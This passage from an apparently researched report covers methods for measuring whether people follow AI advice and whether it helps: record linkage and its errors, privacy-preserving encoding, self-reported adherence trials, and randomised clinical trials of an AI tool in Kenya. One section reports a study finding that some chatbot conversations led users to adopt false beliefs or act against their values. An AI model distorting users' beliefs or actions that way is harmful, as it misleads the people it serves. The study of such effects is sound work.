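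Estimating error rates from small samples also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 recommendations and known error rates, the formulas in Edwards and colleagues give the 60% estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the company estimated the error rates from 100 recommendations that engineers had followed and 100 they had ignored, the standard error would double to 4 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%. When there are no test data, *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* suggests calculating the best and worst cases. If the program finds between 70% and 90% of real matches and makes false links for between 2% and 8% of ignored advice, an observed rate of 50% could mean a true rate from 51% to 71%.

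The correction also assumes that the program's error rates stay the same, which matters most when a developer compares two versions of an assistant. Suppose engineers act on 60% of the recommendations from each version, but they modify 10% of all recommendations from the first and 30% from the second. If the program finds 90% of exact cases and 60% of modified ones, as before, the observed follow rates will be 53% and 47%. Applying the same correction to both gives 64% and 56%, even though the true rate is 60% for both. The developer would have to measure the program's errors separately for each version.

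False links do the most damage when the event is rare. Moore and colleagues conclude that avoiding them then matters much more than finding every match. If 1% of recommendations led to an outage, a program with the error rates above would report nearly 6%. In comparisons between people who received advice and people who did not, false links also put some outcomes in the wrong group. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) shows mathematically that this makes the advice's effect look smaller than it is, while missed links leave a sample that may not represent everyone.

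### Who disappears from linked health data

Linkage errors in health records affect some groups of patients more than others. England's hospital statistics use exact rules to decide which admissions belong to the same patient. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues tested these rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a separate registry had already identified the patients (*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, 2015). The rules wrongly matched only 0.2% of the records that didn't belong together, but missed 4.1% of those that did. The odds of having at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Because a missed match makes a returning patient look like a new one, the rules understated readmissions by 3.8%.

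In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) then added a probabilistic (Fellegi-Sunter) step to the same rules. For admissions between 1998 and 2003, the share of missed matches fell from 8.6% to 2.4%. By 2010 to 2015 the exact rules missed only 0.4% overall, but they still missed 31.6% of matches for patients from outside England, which the extra step reduced to 0.8%. The exact rules had also made homeless patients seem much less likely to return to hospital than they were, and the extra step corrected most of that error. The researchers had no independent record of who the patients were, so they judged both methods against a more detailed probabilistic match, which may have favoured the probabilistic step.

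A high overall match rate can hide gaps like these. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* used a linkage between the English census and health service registers that matched 94.6% of people. But the odds of not being matched were more than four times as high for people in the Chinese, mixed and "other" ethnic groups as for White British people.

Some of these differences come from the quality of the data. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check 62,000 pairs of Indiana records by hand. A Fellegi-Sunter program found 70% to 97% of true matches, depending on the age group and database. It did worse in the newborn screening data than in the hospital data for Asian, Black and White children alike, so the database mattered as well as the group.

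The organisation that keeps the records can matter even more. In *Data Linkage*, Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010) reviewed 33 studies. Of the 14 that compared hospitals or regions, 13 found differences in linkage quality. In one Canadian study, about 22% of identifier codes at community mental health agencies were wrong, against 0.5% at psychiatric hospitals. Similarly, a developer that sells an assistant to many companies should expect customers with tidy change records to seem to follow its advice more often than customers with messy ones, even if their engineers behave the same way.

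A record may also be unlinked because there is nothing to link it to. Cybulski, Chilman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health*, linked the records of a London mental health service to the 2011 census and matched only 50.4% of them. Young adults, people in deprived areas and ethnic minorities were less likely to match, but some of them may never have filled in the census. The researchers could not tell these people from those whose census records they had failed to match, just as a company can't tell an engineer who ignored the advice from one whose change it failed to find. Giving more weight to matched patients from groups that matched less often hardly changed the estimates of who was more likely to die. This is reassuring, but the weights covered only age, gender and deprivation.

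### Linking records without exchanging names

Suppose a health chatbot has advised some users to see a doctor, and a clinic knows who came in. To find out who followed the advice, one organisation would normally have to give the other a list of names. They could instead agree on a secret key and use it to scramble each name into a hash. A third party could then compare the hashes without seeing the names, but would find only exact matches.

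Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, found a way to compare similar names while they are scrambled. Each organisation adds a blank to both ends of a name and splits it into overlapping pairs of letters. SMITH and SMYTH each produce six pairs and share four, so their similarity is 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.67. Each organisation then creates a row of zeros, called a Bloom filter. Two hash functions each convert every letter pair into one position in the row, and the organisation changes the zeros at those positions to ones.

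In a row of 30 positions, SMITH produces 11 ones and SMYTH produces 10, with 8 in the same positions. Their similarity is now 2 × 8 ÷ (11 + 10), or 0.76, slightly higher than before because different letter pairs sometimes land on the same position. In tests with longer rows, Schnell and colleagues matched records about as well as they could with the original names.

Bloom filters are vulnerable because they preserve patterns in the data. If each organisation encodes surnames separately, the most common filter probably stands for the most common surname, and an attacker can match less common surnames by frequency in the same way. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) therefore advises against encoding fields one at a time. Combining all the fields in one filter hides the common names but makes the linkage less accurate,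 because a program can no longer identify which field differs. Someone who has moved to another city may get the same score as two strangers with similar names and birth dates.

Other attacks compare the similarities among the filters with those among a list of real names. Bloom filters gave the least privacy overall of the methods tested in *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025). The tests assumed an attacker who had the same data and settings as the organisations, so a real attacker would probably recover fewer names. *Mainzelliste*, which describes ten years of work on an open-source linkage tool, still calls decoding a Bloom filter "far from impossible". For vulnerable groups, the tool offers secure multi-party computation, in which the organisations calculate the matches together without revealing their data to each other. This method's privacy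 guarantees can be proved mathematically, but *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage* notes that it needs much more computing and communication.

A third party that everyone trusts could also match the records. In the London study, the health service gave patients' names, birth dates and addresses to the Office for National Statistics, which already held the census. The office linked the records, removed the identifying details and kept the result in a secure system, open only to accredited researchers with approved projects. This hides patients' identities from the researchers but not from the office. Encoding the names first would reduce what the third party can see, unless either organisation gave it the secret key used to encode them. The third party could then encode the names in a phone book and compare them with the encoded names it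 had received to identify people.

### The surveillance objection

Linking these records may be wrong even if the encryption is perfect. Someone who asks a chatbot about antidepressants has not agreed to let its developer search for a prescription afterwards. An engineer may not want their manager to know how often they ask an AI for help. Linking also creates a new record of what a person asked and then did, which may reveal more than either original record. People who know their records are being linked may stop asking sensitive questions or switch to personal accounts.

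The most direct answer is to ask for consent, but an employee may find it hard to refuse, and the people who agree may differ from those who don't. In the studies that Bohensky and colleagues reviewed, people in poor health tended to agree to linkage more often, and older people less often. *Linking strategies and biases when matching cohorts to the National Pupil Database* compares two groups of British children. In the group whose families had to opt in, London children from the most deprived areas were over twice as likely as others to have no linked school record. In the other group, whose families were included unless they opted out, there was no significant gap. The groups also differed in other ways, since the second consisted of mental health patients. An opt-out system may produce better data, but it is a weaker form of consent because many people never notice that they have a choice.

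Another reply is that developers need only totals. To calculate and correct a follow rate, a developer needs to know that engineers acted on 600 of 1,000 recommendations, not which engineers they were. The organisation that links the records can also withhold small counts that might identify someone. But totals are less useful for training a model, and somebody still has to link the individual records first.

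The deployer, here the database company, could do the matching, since it already has its own logs and may already have the chats. It would send only totals to the developer, so no outside organisation would learn anything about an individual. But the developer would have to trust matching that it couldn't check, and different customers might count adherence differently. This arrangement also doesn't protect an engineer whose main worry is their employer, so the company should promise not to use the results in performance reviews and should limit who can see them.

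For IT changes, these safeguards seem sufficient, because companies already log what their engineers do to servers. The case is much weaker for someone who uses a chatbot at home. There is no deployer between them and the developer, and the records of what they did belong to their doctor, pharmacy or bank. A developer should not search those records unless the person has explicitly agreed.

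## Asking people what they did with the advice

Suppose a chatbot advises someone who sleeps badly to stop drinking coffee after 2 p.m. for two weeks. No pharmacy, bank or server log will show whether they did. To find out, the developer has to ask them, check whether they mention it in later messages, or get permission to use data from another app.

### The AI Security Institute trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,000 people what they had done with advice from an AI. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their problems in that area, and then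 talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether they included personal information about the user. In the ninth, the control, people talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

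Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the chatbot's advice. About 95% came back to answer, perhaps partly because the second session paid £18 an hour instead of £12. Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

The people who dropped out can't have changed the first figure much. The rate would be about 72% if all of them had ignored the advice and about 77% if all had followed it. What people meant when they said yes is much less clear.

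### What the control group's answers imply

The control group received advice too, because GPT-4o made suggestions even when the subject was gardening or board games. Some of them probably did try a new game. Others may have said they followed the advice because they had already planned to do what it suggested, misremembered, or thought the researchers wanted to hear that.

An extreme assumption shows how much this could matter. Suppose nobody in the control group had really followed any advice, and 59.5% said yes anyway. If people in the other group who hadn't followed their advice were just as ready to say yes, the true rate there would be:

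(0.756 − 0.595) ÷ (1 − 0.595) = 0.40

The true rate is probably higher than 40%, since some of the control group must have been telling the truth. But the trial can't show how much higher.

The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure how much the advice changed behaviour either, because the groups were answering about different advice. Advice to try a board game is easier to follow than advice to confront a manager. To measure the change, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups about the same actions, such as whether they had cut down on coffee.

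They also recorded the answer as yes or no, so someone who tried one suggestion out of ten could count as having followed the advice. People whose conversations contained a higher share of advice were more likely to say they had followed it, perhaps only because they had more suggestions to choose from. The rates for the three main topics were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the topic rates and the overall rate probably cover different groups of people.

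Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered what they did or wanted to make a good impression. How strongly people said they intended to follow the advice right after the chat was a good predictor of whether they later said they had followed it. This could be because intentions lead to actions, or because people like to appear consistent. Younger people, religious believers and frequent chatbot users reported following advice more often, but without a record of their actions, nobody can tell whether they really followed it more often or were just more likely to say they had.

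No outside record confirmed any of the actions. Anthropic has nevertheless cited the trial as finding that people are very likely to adopt AI guidance whether the stakes are high or low. The share who said they followed high-stakes advice stayed above 60%, but the trial established only that people very often say they followed the advice.

Two other experiments give reasons for caution. *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise-coaching app with and without a language model, measuring physical activity with a standard questionnaire. Self-reported activity rose by about 80% in the group with the model, but it rose by slightly more in absolute terms in the group without it. Had the researchers tested only the version with the model, they might have credited the model with the whole increase. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants consulted a human or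 an AI adviser about how to split a sum of money. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when real money was at stake. This shows that people can like advice without acting on it, though it doesn't contradict the trial, because splitting money is not much like repairing a friendship.

### Personalisation and well-being

Of the three settings, only personal information made a reliable difference to how often people said they followed the advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had this information and 73.6% when it didn't, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The model gave no more advice when it had the information, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the advice suited people's circumstances better. They expect a larger effect from commercial chatbots, which may remember dozens of conversations.

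A longer study gives some reason to doubt that. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a Google chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had answers from an intake survey, and a third had no personal information. Repeated use did more than personalisation to shape how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot. How receptive they were to its advice varied with the type of personalisation, so a result from one type may not apply to another.

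The advice in the AI Security Institute's trial brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby on a combined measure of mood, health and satisfaction, but by the follow-up the groups were level. Talking about a hobby seems to have lifted people's mood only briefly.

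People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. But this was just as true in the control group, so the improvement probably had little to do with solving a personal problem. People who feel ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. Some may also have reported both because they thought they were expected to.

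The trial leaves several other explanations open. One 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's general well-being, and a broad questionnaire could miss a narrow benefit such as falling asleep sooner. If many of the people who answered yes had followed the advice only loosely, they may have done too little for it to have an effect. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

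### Signs of action in later messages

A developer can also search existing conversations for users who mention what they did. This costs less than a trial and doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to answer questions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. A small model first filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on false beliefs.

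The study found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them.

These percentages are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software development, so they don't measure how often advice went wrong. They also leave out people who followed good advice and were happy with it, because the study looked only for distortion. Sharma and colleagues regard the rates as a likely lower bound, since people may regret something without telling Claude, or may never realise that the advice misled them. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so a search for expressions of regret alone would have missed these users.

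The study also examined each conversation separately. If the person with the sleep problem opens a new chat two weeks later and writes that giving up afternoon coffee has helped, that chat contains the outcome but not the advice. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each study with the company's analysis tool draws a new random sample, though the company might later support research that follows the same users over time. Linking a user's chats through their account would put the advice and the outcome together, but it would also give the developer a much fuller picture of that person's life.

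Using a model to read the chats can introduce errors. According to Anthropic, a model asked to judge something about every conversation will give an answer even when the text offers no evidence. A model that has to answer yes or no to "Did the user follow the advice?" would therefore give false answers for many cases where the outcome is unknown. It needs a "can't tell" option, and someone should check a sample of its answers against the conversations, which can be difficult when privacy rules prevent researchers from reading them. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic found that badly worded questions led to misleading categories and that these errors were hard to catch.

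One of the outside groups, a Stanford lab, studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. It found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. They did this inside the chat, where Claude could see their requests, and may well have made further changes afterwards.

In coding, an AI developer can sometimes check a model's reading of a conversation against a record of what happened. Anthropic had a model classify sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and compared the results with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as creating or modifying code. This is encouraging, but the agent was changing the code itself, and there is no such log when a person follows advice about coffee.

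### Who never comes back

Someone who doesn't report back after getting advice may have solved the problem, forgotten about it, decided the advice was foolish or asked a different chatbot. They may also be too embarrassed to admit that they followed the advice, or too ill to write.

Even people who continue the conversation usually don't report what they did with the advice. In the conversations Tannenbaum reviewed, no user reported a purchase. Users who followed up asked for more options, compared products, or checked prices and cancellation terms, as people do when they are still deciding. But only 18 conversations had a relevant follow-up, so the review could plausibly have found no reports of a purchase even if up to about 15% of such conversations contain one.

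Later messages can make advice look worse than it is if people return mainly when something goes wrong, or better than it is if they return mainly because they like the chatbot. A developer can't tell which is happening from the messages alone, so it has to contact some of the people who didn't write back.

### Follow-up questions inside the product

Anthropic already has a tool for asking people, called Interviewer, which has Claude conduct automated interviews. From 4 December 2025, a pop-up invited selected Claude.ai users to take part (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI* describes the launch). For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic also collects account data associated with the answers. Interviewer is not available for Anthropic's business products. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic proposed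 using Interviewer to contact people after Claude had advised them.

Automated questions cost little, so a developer could ask thousands of people. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 followed the advice. If 8% of the followers reply and only 2% of the others do, the developer gets 320 answers from followers and 120 from everyone else. It would conclude that 73% of people followed the advice, when only 40% did. Asking 100,000 people would reduce the random error, but at the same reply rates the estimate would still be about 73%.

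A pop-up also reaches only people who open the app again. An email can reach others, but their family or employer could see a message about their antidepressants on the screen. It would be safer to send a neutral message and show the details only after the person signs in.

The wording also matters, because asking "Did you follow our advice?" encourages people to say yes. A developer could first ask what the person did about their sleep, then show the original recommendation and ask how closely their actions matched it. Someone who gave up afternoon coffee only on workdays could then choose "modified" instead of yes or no. The developer can use the advice record to quote the recommendation exactly and to send the follow-up on the date set for checking the result.

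The question should also cover other sources of advice, since a person may have given up coffee because their doctor told them to. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also looking for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals.

### Panels and diaries

A panel is a group of people who agree in advance to answer questions several times. Because the researchers know who is in it, they can send reminders and pay people to stay. The AI Security Institute kept 95% of its participants this way.

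This costs far more than a pop-up. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for an intake survey that typically took 26 minutes and five daily sessions that averaged 26 minutes each, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. That comes to about $56 per person, or roughly $55,000 for the 992 participants, before any fees or staff time. The researchers sent up to three reminders for a session and removed anyone who still missed it. People who can keep to such a schedule may also be better than most at following advice.

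Panel members know they are being studied, and researchers often tell them what to discuss. The people in the AI Security Institute's trial talked about real problems, but only because they had signed up for a paid study, and the researchers told them to treat the advice with caution. People who ask a chatbot for help on their own may respond quite differently.

In a diary study, people record their actions every day, or soon after they happen. This should reduce memory errors, because "When did you last drink coffee today?" is easier to answer than a question about the past two weeks. However, being asked about coffee every evening may itself lead someone to drink less. Comparing the group with people who keep the same diary but receive no advice would reveal this effect.

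### Data that people choose to share

People can also connect an app or device that already records what they do. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in 2024. Participants linked their accounts with MyFitnessPal, a food-logging app, which let the chatbot compare its advice with what they entered each day.

The trial took a lot of work from everyone involved. The researchers taught participants to install the apps and connect their accounts. Automated checks looked each morning for incomplete or implausible entries from the day before, and reminders went out in the afternoon and evening to people who had stopped logging. Participants received a voucher for each weekly questionnaire they completed. The chatbot also temporarily lost access to the MyFitnessPal data for reasons the researchers couldn't control.

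A food log is largely self-report, because people enter their own meals and can leave out snacks. Data from a fitness tracker or a pharmacy doesn't depend on memory in the same way, but it covers only people who own the device or use that pharmacy and are willing to share their data.

Medical records can show effects that patients might not mention or know about. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot that tended to advise caution about medication and encourage diagnostic tests. Hospital records showed that these patients received fewer prescriptions and more tests than patients without access. The researchers could estimate the effect of access, called the intention-to-treat effect, by comparing the two groups, without asking each patient whether they had followed the advice.

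The records have gaps too. The researchers could see whether patients returned to the same hospital within two weeks, but a patient who went to a different hospital would look like one who had recovered.

| Method | Cost | Who responds | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading later messages | Low | People who return and mention what they did | Silence has many meanings |
| Question inside the product | Low | Often a small share, and only people who return | People who followed the advice may reply more often |
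| Paid panel | High | Most members, if the pay is good | Volunteers behave differently from ordinary users |
| Diary | High | People willing to answer every day | Keeping the diary can change behaviour |
| Connected app or device | High at first, then lower | People who own it and agree to share | Missing entries and gaps in coverage |
| Medical records | High, with strict privacy controls | Patients covered by the experiment | Actions outside the hospital don't appear |

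### Checking answers against records

These methods work better together, because a developer can use an expensive one to correct the results of a cheap one. Suppose a health chatbot advises people to collect a repeat prescription. Of 2,000 people who answer a follow-up question, 1,500 (75%) say they collected it. A random 200 of them also let the developer check their pharmacy records. Of these 200, 150 say they collected the prescription and 50 say they didn't, but the records show a collection for only 110 of the 150, and for 5 of the 50.

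Applying these shares to all 2,000 people gives:

1,500 × (110 ÷ 150) + 500 × (5 ÷ 50) = 1,150

The corrected rate is 57.5%, well below the 75% that people reported. The calculation assumes that the pharmacy records are complete and that the 200 people are typical of everyone who answered. If the developer had relied on volunteers instead of a random sample, the second assumption would be doubtful, because people who misreport what they did have good reason not to share their records. The correction also doesn't cover people who never answered the question. To learn about them, the developer could pick a few hundred at random and spend much more on reaching each one, by contacting them repeatedly and paying them to reply.

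## Working out whether the advice caused the outcome

Even a perfect record of who followed the advice would not show what the advice achieved, because people who follow advice tend to differ from people who don't. The best-known evidence comes from a heart disease trial in which some patients consistently took a placebo.

### The men who took their placebo

Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of five treatments. One was clofibrate, a drug that changes the level of fats in the blood. It made no detectable difference to survival. Within five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those on the placebo.

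In a trial of clofibrate, about a third of the men in both the drug and placebo groups took less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, so people wondered whether the drug had helped those who took it properly. In 1980 the trial's researchers reported that men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate had died less often than those who took less. But they found the same pattern in the placebo group, where about 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, against about 28% of the others. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have concluded that clofibrate saved lives.

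Murray and Hernán (2018) recount in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that adjusting for other differences between the men did not remove the gap. Men who take their pills carefully may also eat better and see their doctor sooner. Causation can also run the other way, since a man who becomes very ill may stop taking his pills.

*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a similar pattern among women on a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of it died at 1.56 times the rate of the others and broke their hips at twice the rate. The paper also cites research linking better adherence to fewer motor vehicle and workplace accidents, which heart medication is unlikely to prevent. Differences between people who follow advice and people who don't may also explain why those in the AI Security Institute's trial who said they had followed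 the advice improved more.

### Two effects of the same advice

Random assignment avoids this problem by comparing everyone who was offered advice, whether or not they followed it, with everyone who wasn't. Suppose the database company records 2,000 incidents in which a server refuses connections. The assistant works out a new connection limit for each one, but the company shows it to the engineer in only 1,000 incidents, chosen at random. In the others, the company stores the advice so that it can check whether the engineer happened to set the same limit.

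| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Engineer took the advised action | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| Engineer resolved the incident within an hour | 700 (70%) | 650 (65%) |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the two columns, whether or not anyone followed the advice:

70% − 65% = 5 percentage points

The complier effect is the effect of the advised action in cases where the advice changed what the engineer did. The advice raised the share of engineers taking the action from 10% to 60%, so it changed the action in 500 incidents. If the 50 extra resolutions all came from those 500 incidents, the effect is:

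5 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 10 percentage points

A company without the hidden-advice group might compare followers with non-followers instead. Among the 1,000 incidents with advice, engineers who took the advised action resolved 480 of 600 (80%), and those who didn't resolved 220 of 400 (55%). This comparison makes the action seem to add 25 percentage points, two and a half times its real effect.

Dividing the incidents by what the engineer would have done with and without advice shows where the extra 15 points come from. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, use the standard names for these groups. Always-takers take the action regardless of the advice, never-takers never take it, and compliers take it only when advised. Nobody can tell which group a single incident belongs to, but the totals might look like this if always-takers resolve 90% of their incidents:

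| Group | Incidents in each column | Resolved with advice | Resolved without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Compliers | 500 | 390 (78%) | 340 (68%) |
| Never-takers | 400 | 220 (55%) | 220 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 650 |

Even without advice, engineers would have resolved 68% of the compliers' incidents but only 55% of the never-takers'. Perhaps engineers ignore the advice when a failing disk or some other unusual fault makes the incident harder to resolve. The 90% figure for the always-takers is a guess, but it doesn't affect the complier effect, because the always-takers contribute equally to both columns.

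The company needs the intention-to-treat effect to decide whether the assistant is worth paying for, since some engineers will always ignore its advice. The developer may care more about the complier effect, which shows whether the recommended action was good. Neither effect shows what would have happened if the never-takers had followed the advice, and they may have had good reasons not to.

Both estimates are also uncertain. With 1,000 incidents in each column, the intention-to-treat effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 points, and the complier effect from about 2 to 18. If the advice had changed the action in only 100 incidents instead of 500, the company would divide the intention-to-treat effect by 0.10, and the estimate of the complier effect would be almost useless.

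Comparing people who took an action with people who didn't can make a harmful action look helpful. Della Penna and colleagues imagine a treatment that lowers everyone's well-being by 0.25. Rich, healthy patients always take it, while poorer, less healthy patients take it only when advised. Suppose each group has 100 patients, the richer group starts with a well-being of 1 and the poorer group with 0, and a random half of each group receives the advice. After treatment, the 150 people who took it average about 0.42 and the 50 who didn't average 0, so the treatment seems to help. But people who received the advice average 0.25, against 0.375 for those who didn't, a difference of −0.125. The advice changes behaviour only in the poorer group, which is half of all patients, so dividing −0.125 by 0.5 gives the true effect of −0.25.

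### How modified and shared advice break the calculation

The intention-to-treat effect needs random assignment, and it needs the advice in one case not to affect the outcome of another. The complier effect needs three more conditions:

- The advice changes what at least some people do.
- Nobody does the opposite of the advice because they received it, as an engineer who distrusts AI might.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the action that the company counts as following it.

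The last condition fails when people modify the advice. Suppose 100 of the 400 engineers who didn't take the exact action raised the limit to a different number because of the advice, and this resolved 15 extra incidents. Only 35 of the 50 extra resolutions then came from the 500 engineers who followed the advice exactly, so the effect of the exact action was 7 points. The company would credit all 50 to those engineers and get 10 points. If it counted modifications as following the advice, it would get 50 ÷ 600, or 8.3 points, which is a valid average over everyone whose action the advice changed but isn't the effect of any single action. The intention-to-treat effect stays at 5 points however the company scores the modifications.

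Advice that passes between colleagues affects both calculations. If engineers who saw the advice tell their colleagues about it, the share of engineers in the hidden-advice group who take the action might rise from 10% to 30%. If the action helps these additional engineers as much as the others, the group resolves 67% of its incidents, and the intention-to-treat effect falls from 5 points to 3. The complier effect stays at 10 points, because 3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.30) = 10. But colleagues may pass on something more general, such as a habit of checking memory use early. If that leads to the hidden-advice group resolving 67% of its incidents without changing how many engineers take the advised action, the complier effect appears to be 3 ÷ 0.50, or 6 points.

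An engineer can also apply a lesson from one incident to the next. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they see more of it. Some people come to rely on the advice too much, some start ignoring it, and others gradually learn when to trust it.

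Suppose engineers who have never seen the assistant resolve 65% of incidents, and those who have used it for months resolve 70% with it and 68% when it is switched off. Switching it on and off at random for the experienced engineers would show a benefit of 2 points, although the assistant has added 5 points. Randomly assigning each engineer to work either with or without the assistant throughout the study avoids this error, but it requires more incidents because one person's incidents tend to have similar results.

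### AI Consult in Nairobi

Two studies of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics assigned the tool to clinicians in this way. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship.

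*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier study, which Penda ran with OpenAI from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the rest, the tool stored its alerts without showing them, which Penda calls shadow mode. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

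| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Approximate error rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% → 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% → 49% |

The error rates are calculated from the study's published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. They cover the main period of the study, which began in March. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, too little to distinguish from chance, and clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians in shadow mode did. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. After that, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The results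 therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and Penda's campaign.

These are intention-to-treat comparisons, so they don't depend on who chose to follow the advice. But the doctors judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

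The study found no clear effect on patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Their reactions were also an unreliable measure of the quality of care. Of the patients whom doctors judged to have received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought help elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of the others. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients may have been happier when they got the drugs they wanted.

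A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on this trial, which ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days and reached nearly all of them. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

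Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true difference could plausibly be from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. Michigan Public (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

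The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. According to Michigan Public, a trial would need about 139,000 people. So the trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but it doesn't show that the tool has no effect on them. Note quality improved again, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans.

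The trial also shows how hard it would be to calculate a complier effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Counting only full adherence as compliance, rather than full or partial adherence, would make the complier effect for these visits almost four times as large, assuming that nobody without the tool would have taken the advised actions.

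Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings, and the researchers could not stop them from talking about cases. In the earlier study, one clinician noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues expect that any such sharing made the tool's effect look smaller. A newer model than GPT-4o might also do better.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge requires an arrested person to pay cash bail, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved well if released without it. Similarly, if an engineer restarts a server, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered on its own.

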